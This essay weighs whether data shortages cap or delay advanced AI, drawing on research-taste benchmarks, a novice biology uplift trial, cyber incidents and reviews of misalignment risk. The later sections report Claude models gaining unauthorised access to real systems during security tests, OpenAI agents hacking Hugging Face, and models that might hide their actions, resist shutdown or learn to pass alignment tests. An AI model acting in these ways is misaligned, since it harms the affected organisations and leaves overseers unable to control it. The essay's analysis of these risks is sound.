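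Tests from 2026 fit this pattern, though they don't prove what causes it. In Anthropic's Project Fetch experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone to program and operate a robot dog. It was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task that people had completed less than a year earlier, but it still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.7, did less well at finding faults in running computer systems. On ITBench-AA, a test built by IBM and Artificial Analysis, models read logs and trace connections between programs to find what caused a breakdown. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47%, according to an account on Hugging Face from May. Companies publish a great deal of code but rarely release records of how their staff diagnose outages.

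Office routines fall somewhere in between. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 69% on a test of business workflows designed by the automation company Zapier. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%. Scores on different tests can't be ranked against each other, because the tests differ in difficulty and in the models they cover.

willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, makes the stronger claim that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software if they had the same amount of training data for them. That may be right, but software has two advantages at once. It has rich public records, and a computer can check the work cheaply. A comparison between software and medicine can't show which advantage matters more.

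Mathematicians publish finished proofs but seldom the hunches and failed attempts that led to them, so the record of how they work is poor. But models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in a field where a computer can check each proof. Practice can therefore make up for missing records of how experts think when answers are easy to check. This suggests that models will improve quickly at finding faults in computer systems, since a developer can break a test system on purpose and see whether the model finds the cause. Models will probably take longer to learn to diagnose old factory machines, because each wrong guess could stop production.

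### What companies pay for expert knowledge

Developers can buy some of the missing material. 刘劲 and 段磊 report that Google pays about $60 million a year for Reddit's discussions, and that OpenAI agreed to pay the publisher News Corp more than $250 million over five years. These deals cover existing text, which contains only some of what experts know.

Developers commission new material from experts, and willdepue estimates that they now spend about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers. One supplier, Mercor, is three years old, has a few million experts under contract, and is rumoured to have revenue of $2 billion. Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for about 49% of another supplier, Scale AI.

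If all $7 billion went to experts paid $100 an hour, it would fund 70 million hours of work, or 35,000 years at 2,000 hours a year. The true figure is lower because the suppliers keep a share, but it is still far more teaching than any human apprentice receives, and developers can reuse the results in every later model.

Experts paid to write out their reasoning will still leave out whatever they can't put into words, as Polanyi argued. A company could get around this by recording the work itself, such as the screens an accountant opened, the queries she ran and the corrections she made. But a business whose advantage lies in its methods has good reason to refuse to allow this, as a commenter on willdepue's essay objects. Many businesses also have little usable data to sell. In a 2024 survey cited by 刘劲 and 段磊, only about 12% of organisations thought their data was good and accessible enough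 for effective use of AI.

Missing know-how that can be recorded is probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because doing so requires no new invention. The effort already costs billions of dollars a year. Progress will be slowest where records are confidential and results are hard to judge.

### Learning from an agent's own experience

An AI system that learned from the results of its own actions would depend less on what people have recorded. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose AI agents that learn continuously over months or years instead of handling short, separate conversations. An agent would act directly in the digital or physical world, and its rewards would come from the measured effects of its actions. For example, a health assistant might learn from changes in a user's sleep and resting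 heart rate rather than from a person's opinion of its advice.

Silver and Sutton argue that a human judge can reward only ideas whose value the judge recognises. A judge who thinks a good treatment sounds absurd will mark it down, and training will make the model less likely to suggest it again. Measuring the treatment's effect could reveal the mistake. But a measurement such as heart rate captures only part of health, so an assistant trained to lower it might recommend something harmful. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust which measurements count.

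Mathematics provides the best evidence for the proposal so far, because a proof checker supplies this kind of reward. Robotics has promising results too. RL-100 trains robots first on human demonstrations and then through trial and error. Robots trained this way completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks, and one ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, these results show that practice can make a known skill reliable, but they don't show that a robot can learn any skill it needs.

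Newer language models are also better at learning from their mistakes within a single test. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game that no model could have read about, in which the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. Most models did about equally well on their first try, averaged over this game and a pendulum-balancing task, but newer ones improved far more on later tries. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. It kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation, and built tools to help it play.

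Experience has helped much less with open-ended work. R&D World describes an experiment that gave AI agents six days and $3,000 each to do research. They reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers competently, but they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers' scores amounted to rejection. Agents can work on a weak hypothesis for days before anything goes clearly wrong, whereas in a game they see the effect of a move at once.

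Many of these systems don't learn in the way that Silver and Sutton have in mind. In the humanoid test, for instance, a model's parameters stayed the same, and it carried only a set of files from practice to the new scenes. Like a plumber's notebook, such files work for facts and procedures but less well for the feel of a tool.

However, a model may be able to learn much local knowledge on the job if it can keep notes. No corpus will show which valve sticks in a particular block of flats, and the answer may change after the next repair. Hugh-Jones doubts that a planner's know-how would carry over even from Leeds to Bristol. But a new caretaker doesn't know the building either, and learns by reading old repair orders, asking the tenants and trying the valves. An AI agent with access to the building's records and a way to keep notes could read the orders and question the tenants, then ask a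 person to try the valves.

Robots have to learn local knowledge separately at every site. A developer who has paid for recordings of a skill can copy the trained skill to a million robots, but somebody has to give each robot access to its own building and time to get to know it. More training data won't remove the need for that access and time, though better learning on the job could reduce it. Some local knowledge will also disappear before any agent can ask about it, as the recipe for limestone-based bricks did.

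## Do data limits rule out or delay AI that far surpasses people?

People who expect data to hold AI back don't always separate two arguments. The *ceiling argument* is that models that learn from what people produce will level off near the best human performance. The *delay argument* is that AI can go well past that level, but only as fast as somebody gathers data from the real world. For example, a robot that has to learn each building separately will take longer to become useful, but it may still end up better than any human caretaker. A ceiling would make *superintelligence* (AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task) less likely, while a delay would only make it later.

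### The case for a ceiling

Chess programs left people behind long ago. In late 2023 the best program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3545, and the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, had 2839. By the standard rating formula, Stockfish would take about 98% of the points in a match. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued at the time, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, that chess gives people the wrong idea about AI. Lee's argument has four steps:

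1. A chess program can look many moves ahead because the rules are exact and nothing is hidden, so more computing power makes it stronger.
2. Inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge as on computing power.
3. A model gets its knowledge from people, so on many tasks its performance will level off once it knows what they know.
4. New knowledge comes from trial and error in the physical world, which is slow and needs people's help.

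Lee compared the model to a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 textbooks wouldn't give the student a superhuman understanding of physics, because they contain little that is new. Lee expected developers to build models that learn more from fewer documents, and thought the shortage of text might therefore prove illusory. But Lee thought the ceiling would remain, because it comes from a shortage of knowledge.

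A commenter on the essay objected that DeepMind's program AlphaStar plays the video game StarCraft better than almost everyone, although the game hides much of what the opponent is doing. Hidden information alone therefore doesn't keep a program at the human level. But AlphaStar could practise as often as its developers liked, whereas nobody can fight a war or launch a product thousands of times to see what happens.

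The ceiling argument also has a version about cost. A language model can imitate the cleverest writers in its training data, and perhaps extrapolate a little further, but it has no examples of text by anyone much cleverer. To go on, developers would need their best model to write a new corpus for a bigger model to learn from. Suppose that a model *k* times as capable needs *k* times as many parameters. By DeepMind's Chinchilla results, it also needs about *k* times as many tokens. Each token costs *k* times as much to write, because the model writing it is bigger too. The cost of the new corpus therefore rises by

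*k* × *k* = *k*².

Doubling capability would quadruple the computing power needed. If the available computing power only doubled with each generation, and the first generation took a year, the next three would take two, four and eight years. Progress would slow instead of speeding up into an "intelligence explosion".

This calculation depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that we can say how many parameters it takes to make a model "twice as capable", when nobody knows how to measure that. The second is that a learner needs text by something as capable as itself, which isn't true of AlphaZero or of language models that train on their own checked proofs. Even if the calculation is right, it implies only that each further step would be harder, and it doesn't rule out AI that is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

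### Can a predictor surpass the people it predicts?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues against the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and argues that the difficulty of this task doesn't stop at the level of the cleverest person who wrote any of it.

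Predicting a text may be harder than writing it. The author of a murder mystery, for example, can choose the culprit before writing the clues. Another example, from Yudkowsky, is a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer can start with the primes and multiply them, but a model must factor each product to predict what follows. Similarly, a scientist writing a paper copies the results from an instrument, but a model that predicted them would have to know how the experiment would turn out.

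The training task doesn't limit models to human-level performance. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed with this point, though they found other parts of the reasoning confused. But this doesn't guarantee that training will take a model far beyond the human level. For example, lists of primes are a minute share of web text, so getting better at predicting them hardly lowers the average error that training minimizes.

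Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that a predictor would become much smarter than a person "in the limit", but thought that training error alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking before then. If a model is useful mainly because it copies the steps a person would take, its useful abilities could stay near the human level for some time while its predictions keep improving.

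A model could also outdo people without being cleverer than the best expert in any field, by working faster, running in many copies and knowing many fields at once, none of which needs new data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands as AI systems take over research and engineering. If 100,000 copies each matched an expert's quality and pace but worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, they would do the work of 420,000 experts.

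The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that speed matters this much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that most work doesn't require fast reactions or long calculations, and that when it does, people can build narrow tools for those parts and stay in charge of the rest. They also propose a limit on performance unrelated to training data. Some events are partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong, and they think trained people are already close to as good as possible at many tasks. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

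These predictions are specific enough to test, but they don't extend to every kind of work. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that mathematicians were far from the best possible performance, and that a model could go beyond the knowledge in human text. The ceiling argument therefore fails as a general claim about models trained on human output, though it may hold for tasks that depend on chance or on undiscovered facts.

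### The case for delay

The delay argument starts from Lee's fourth step, which these replies don't refute. Lee recounts that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for the light bulb's filament. Testing one a day would take more than four years. A better theory could rule out most of the materials in advance, and a bigger laboratory could test many at once. But without a reliable shortcut, testing whether a bulb lasts 1,000 hours still takes about six weeks.

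The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the fear of AI takeover, told Lee that a superintelligence might avoid most of this testing. It could choose designs that work even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. Greater intelligence can reduce the number of tests needed, though it can't always make a given test shorter.

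In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue applies a similar argument to the whole economy, saying companies will automate work only as fast as they can collect data about it. The last few percent of a job may matter most, because a system that handles 99% of the work still needs a person beside it. Companies will therefore pay more and more for data on rare cases. willdepue expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030, so spending would have to nearly double every year from about $7 billion now.

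This kind of delay can be short. willdepue thinks that only a lack of data keeps AI from doing most office work, and that physical work is about three years behind. On this view, developers can buy data as they buy chips.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes an obstacle that money alone can't remove. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed begins by claiming that AI systems get good at what they practise. For most tasks, web text contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the task, so learning from it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

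Reed then considers two ways around the missing data. Developers could make models learn more from each example, but if there are no relevant examples, even a thousandfold improvement wouldn't help. They could also generate practice data in simulations, but automated researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether success in a simulation meant success outside it. Reed notes that on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist yet. Even customers don't know exactly which products will sell until companies offer them. Reed concludes that the necessary data will come only from using AI throughout the economy.

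The argument's weak point is its claim that relevant data is entirely missing. Text about negotiation contains information about what people want and how they respond, even though it isn't a record of negotiating. A new diplomat also starts from such accounts, then learns on the job. Reed doubts that AI researchers could design a system that learns this well, since they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on, as evolution had. But a way of learning developed on one set of problems can work on very different ones. Evolution shaped human learning through problems such as finding food and getting on with neighbours, and people have used it to learn to fly helicopters.

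Another objection, from a reader of Reed's essay, is that companies will put AI to work first in industries where that is easy, such as online software, and the data from those industries may improve models enough to make the harder ones easier. AI progress would then still depend on the pace of deployment, but it could be fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on safety and institutions. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't safely collect data by putting thousands of unreliable cars on the road. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that many organisations will have to go through their own slow trial and error, because much of what they know is unwritten. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, and the public won't let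 AI developers run those as fast as they like.

In 2025 Narayanan and his co-author thought that automation of AI research would probably increase gradually, without a single moment when AI began to improve itself. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, Narayanan adds that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that superintelligence would follow automatically. A system that improved itself in a laboratory could propose better cancer drugs, but testing them often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

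### AI research as the exception

The strongest reply to the delay argument is that developers could automate AI research first, then use the resulting systems to find methods that need much less data from the outside world. Unlike researchers in most other fields, AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and many of their experiments return a score within hours. AI companies also have full records of their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files.

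*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do one part of this work, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. It used eight new research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. In each run, the model under test described an experiment in words, and a separate model, the same in every run, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model under test then chose the next experiment. This continued until it had used 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip or 120 hours had passed.

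The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, which means it would typically match in about 17 hours what took the best expert 40. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between problems. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

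The measures improved at very different rates:

| Measure | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, 2023 to December 2025 | 14.0 months | 1.8-fold |
| Compute multiplier, since December 2025 | 3.0 months | 16-fold |
| Quality of the final result, 2023 to 2026 | 14.6 months | 1.8-fold |

Models are rapidly getting faster at reaching an expert's score, but the quality of their final results is improving no faster than before. The last row may matter more for whether AI will *far surpass* people.

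Jaffe and Sherburn point out that their problems are easier to score than much of the work at leading companies, which also uses far more than one chip. They withheld the scoring method in four of the problems, since real researchers often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the human experts had known the scoring method. The models also checked their results less carefully than the best experts, who first measured how much a score varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

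None of the models produced a truly new idea. The team had another model classify 540 final submissions, and it found none with a component that was missing from the published literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments found none either. The human experts' submissions also lacked any such component, which weakens this as evidence for a ceiling. Most of them, like most of the best model runs, combined known methods in a new way. Eight problems that take 40 hours each are probably a poor test of whether people or models can make fundamental discoveries.

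TasteVal also gives the model its problem, and choosing the problem is a large part of research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, chance could shift the model's score by about ten points either way. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The models found the researchers' general directions more easily than their specific approaches, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't bring the models close to the human level.

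Both tests reward agreement with people, so they can show that models don't yet choose problems as experts do, but they couldn't detect a model whose judgment was better than any of the researchers'. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that every part of research is improving as fast as the part that TasteVal measures.

That doubt affects forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. The share of simulations in which better research judgment alone set off a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, applies to research at the scale of leading companies, and that the unmeasured parts of judgment improve as quickly as the measured parts.

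Even inside a data centre, AI research takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that progress can't shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time between generations of AI falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All of them together would then take

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

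If training and testing a new model always takes at least three months, at most eight generations fit into those two years. Ability could still grow quickly. If it doubled every three months, it would increase 16-fold in a year.

The evidence better supports the reply's claim that AI can speed up AI research than its claim that this will quickly produce superhuman ability everywhere else. TasteVal is consistent with Reed's view, since Reed already treats code as an exception. An AI-designed learning method that let a system pick up an unfamiliar real-world job from very few examples would count against Reed's view. With such a method, a system would need fewer clinical trials, test flights or product launches to learn from, but each would still take time.

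### Designs other than language models

A limit on language models wouldn't necessarily apply to other kinds of AI. LeCun considers language models a dead end but still expects machines to match people in every field. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* covers a more worrying version of this position. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a qualitatively different, "brainlike" kind of AI will come after today's models, and he puts a high probability on disaster.

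The ceiling argument is about learning from human output, so it doesn't apply to a system that learns mostly from its own experience. The delay argument applies more widely, because even a brainlike system would have to wait for the results of a drug trial, and it couldn't look up what customers want before they had made any choices. It might need far fewer examples, though, as people do, which would shorten the wait.

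No other design yet comes close to language models across as wide a range of tasks. This objection is therefore a better reason not to rule out superintelligence than to expect it soon. But developers can use language models to search for a better design, so progress in language models affects how soon they might find one.

### Probability, dates and the spread of power

The ceiling argument mainly affects the probability of superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century if there is no ceiling, then comes to believe there is a 20% chance that a ceiling applies to every design. Their overall probability falls to 0.8 × 70% = 56%. A ceiling that applied only to language models would lower it less, because another design might reach superintelligence.

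If Reed's argument for a delay is right, superintelligence would arrive later and with more warning. It couldn't emerge by surprise from a sealed data centre, because AI systems would first have to work in hospitals, factories and offices, where people can see what they do. Reed suggests that governments may therefore be paying too much attention to AI that companies use only internally. Reed still doesn't expect life to look remotely normal in 50 years.

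Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every mental task, but doubts that a single system will do so quickly enough to take over the world. More computing power can improve an AI system at anything, while knowledge of French literature doesn't help it design rockets. Lee therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips. Armies and weapons makers won't share what they know with a rogue system. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly that central planning failed because no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

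However, if rocket and chip companies both sell their records to the same AI developer, one model can learn from both, and the developer can make as many copies of that model as it likes. willdepue expects exclusive data to become a major advantage for the AI companies that own it, and thinks targeted data collection already helps explain OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. willdepue also worries that China could organise data collection on a national scale. Reed thinks businesses with valuable data have more bargaining power than they realise, but that AI companies may respond by taking over whole industries. Scarce data could therefore spread power among many firms or concentrate it in a few, depending on who collects the data and whether its owners agree to sell.

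Narayanan and Kapoor want the limits on AI's power to come from outside the systems. In a later guide to their views, AI as Normal Technology says that many of these limits are external "and should be". The length of a drug trial, for example, depends partly on biology, which no government can change, and partly on rules about what to test before selling a drug, which a government can relax. Some of the delay will therefore last only as long as people choose to keep such rules.

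## Which catastrophic harms depend on knowledge the data lacks?

A drug company has to test a medicine on thousands of patients before selling it, but someone who wants to cause harm doesn't need a regulator's approval or a product that works every time. Obstacles that slow the useful applications of AI may therefore slow the harmful ones less. Missing data makes a catastrophe less likely only if the catastrophe requires knowledge that models lack and that nobody working with them can easily supply. This is most plausible for biological weapons, which somebody has to make in a laboratory, and least plausible for attacks on computers.

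### Biological weapons and laboratory skill

Biologists learn many of their skills by working in the lab. Written methods seldom convey how healthy cells look or how to work out why an experiment failed. If making a biological weapon requires this tacit knowledge, a novice who follows a chatbot's advice will still fail, because the chatbot can pass on only what the papers contain.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants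 worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
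| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differ by one person on the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with growing cells, but that result is statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. The group with AI also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

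The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than a moderate one. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but both groups did far worse. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6.

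It's also unclear how much of the difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge. Experts had expected growing cells to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half the internet group managed it without one. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so some of the know-how that text leaves out was available on video. The DNA assembly task went badly partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Information about which materials to use can be written down, and later models may make this mistake less often.

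The trial provides only limited evidence about what a real attacker could do. The researchers made the task easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not asking anyone to carry out the whole process. But the participants had only eight weeks, couldn't ask another person for help and mostly lacked the background to notice when a model was wrong. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

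Models look much stronger on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and fixing failed experiments, and its designers left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test and gives the experts' score as 21.1% on the part that doesn't need images. Hong and colleagues note that leading models were already outperforming experts on such benchmarks.

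The test covers practical knowledge that used to come mainly from experience. But if someone can put a question and its answer into words, the knowledge isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense of knowledge people can't express. Much of what people call tacit knowledge in biology may be know-how that few have published. Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that language models can already substitute for some of it. A high score still doesn't show that a novice would know what to ask or could put the answer into practice.

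Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the supposed barrier most directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND. They argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger by wrongly assuming that weapons development requires tacit knowledge. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, most of what makes a technical project succeed can be described in words, so a model can coach a motivated person through it.

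The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, but it involved chemistry, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Novices also need more than accurate guidance, as Hong and colleagues' participants found. Still, their trial measured how ordinary volunteers do on average, whereas a catastrophe might need only one unusually capable and persistent person. Brent and McKelvey deny that the need for hands-on skill rules out an attack, and the evidence supports that position better than it would support a claim that such skill no longer matters.

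AI companies don't treat missing laboratory skill as enough protection. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model helps people with biological work. He also said that the company had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons that August, after finding a gap in its safety classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The new rating was still no higher than "low", but the company would have had little reason to raise its estimate over the gap if it thought that lack of skill alone would stop an attacker.

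In November, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the company's higher threshold, for novel weapons. The company already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. Outsiders can't easily check such judgements. At a January discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026), experts said that tacit knowledge and the natural variability of biological data make the risk hard to evaluate.

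The need for hands-on skill therefore probably reduces the risk from untrained people, at least with models as capable as those of mid-2025. It protects less against people who already have laboratory training. Better advice, instructional video and automated equipment could all weaken this protection. The physical work also takes time and materials, which gives governments a chance to intervene even if a model explains the science well.

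### Attacks on computers

Hardly any of the knowledge needed to break into a computer comes from touch or smell. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, security researchers describe the flaws they find, and manuals explain how systems should work. A model can also practise on test systems, where each attempt either succeeds or fails, usually within minutes. Computer security is therefore much more like mathematics and programming than like laboratory biology.

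In 2026 models became good enough at hacking to cause trouble by accident. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically. The UK's AI Security Institute later gave its successor, Claude Mythos 5, a standard exercise in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

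Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

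*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) also lists an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These incidents were not catastrophes, but the models could already break into real systems without better coverage of human life in their training data.

Training data lacks some facts an attacker would want, such as how a particular company has arranged its network. But an intruder can learn much of this by exploring the network after breaking in. Causing lasting physical damage may be harder. To disable a power grid, an attacker might have to understand specialised equipment with few public records and predict how the operators would respond. Missing data could offer some protection there, though people who work with the equipment could supply the missing knowledge.

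Withholding text about computer security is also less attractive than withholding text about dangerous biological viruses. Finding a software flaw takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it, so removing that knowledge would make models less useful to defenders. An attack's success is likely to depend more on how quickly people fix their software and who has access to the strongest models than on the text those models were trained on.

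### Losing control of an AI system

People could lose control of an AI system if it pursued something they didn't want and they could no longer correct it or switch it off. Researchers call the first condition *misalignment*, meaning that a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned system would also have to get past whatever people did to stop it.

Most of the abilities an AI system would need for this don't involve a body. It would need to make long plans, conceal what it was doing, operate computers, and persuade or pay people to help. Text contains a great deal about all of these. Heads of government rarely repair power stations or fly aircraft, but they can instruct others to do both. An AI system with money and an internet connection could similarly hire a plumber without knowing what plumbers learn by touch.

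Some of this risk starts inside AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This pilot assessed the chance that AI agents used within such companies would run outside their developers' control. These agents work where AI companies keep the best records, and they already have legitimate access to computers.

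Physical know-how matters more to what happens afterwards. Chips wear out, and factories and power stations depend on engineers who know things that nobody has written down. A system that killed these people too early might destroy its own means of running. This is a reason to doubt that an AI system would quickly wipe out humanity, but not to think that people would stay in charge. The system could leave the engineers at work and still resist being switched off, and advances in robotics would make it less dependent on them.

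### Why METR's reviewers thought the risk was low

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues, among other things, that its own models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026.

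Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

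Their reasoning makes it important to know how long the limits will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being seriously misaligned, and that a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%.

If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 40% chance of being capable enough, the risk is 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%, which is 40 times as high. This increase might never happen if the limits came from a lack of knowledge that models can't acquire.

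The weaknesses that evaluators describe look like poor judgement on computer tasks rather than missing bodily experience. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Developers can train models to improve this kind of judgement, although it is harder to score than a proof. METR also said that its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

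By November, the limits that currently keep AI systems safe looked less secure. If these systems speed up AI research, they could help remove those limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

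The safety researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can put a firm limit on the risk, even for the next few months. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and points out that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that a model has learned to do well on those tests. A low risk estimate for the models of July 2026 therefore gives limited reassurance about those of 2027.

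### When missing data makes a model more dangerous

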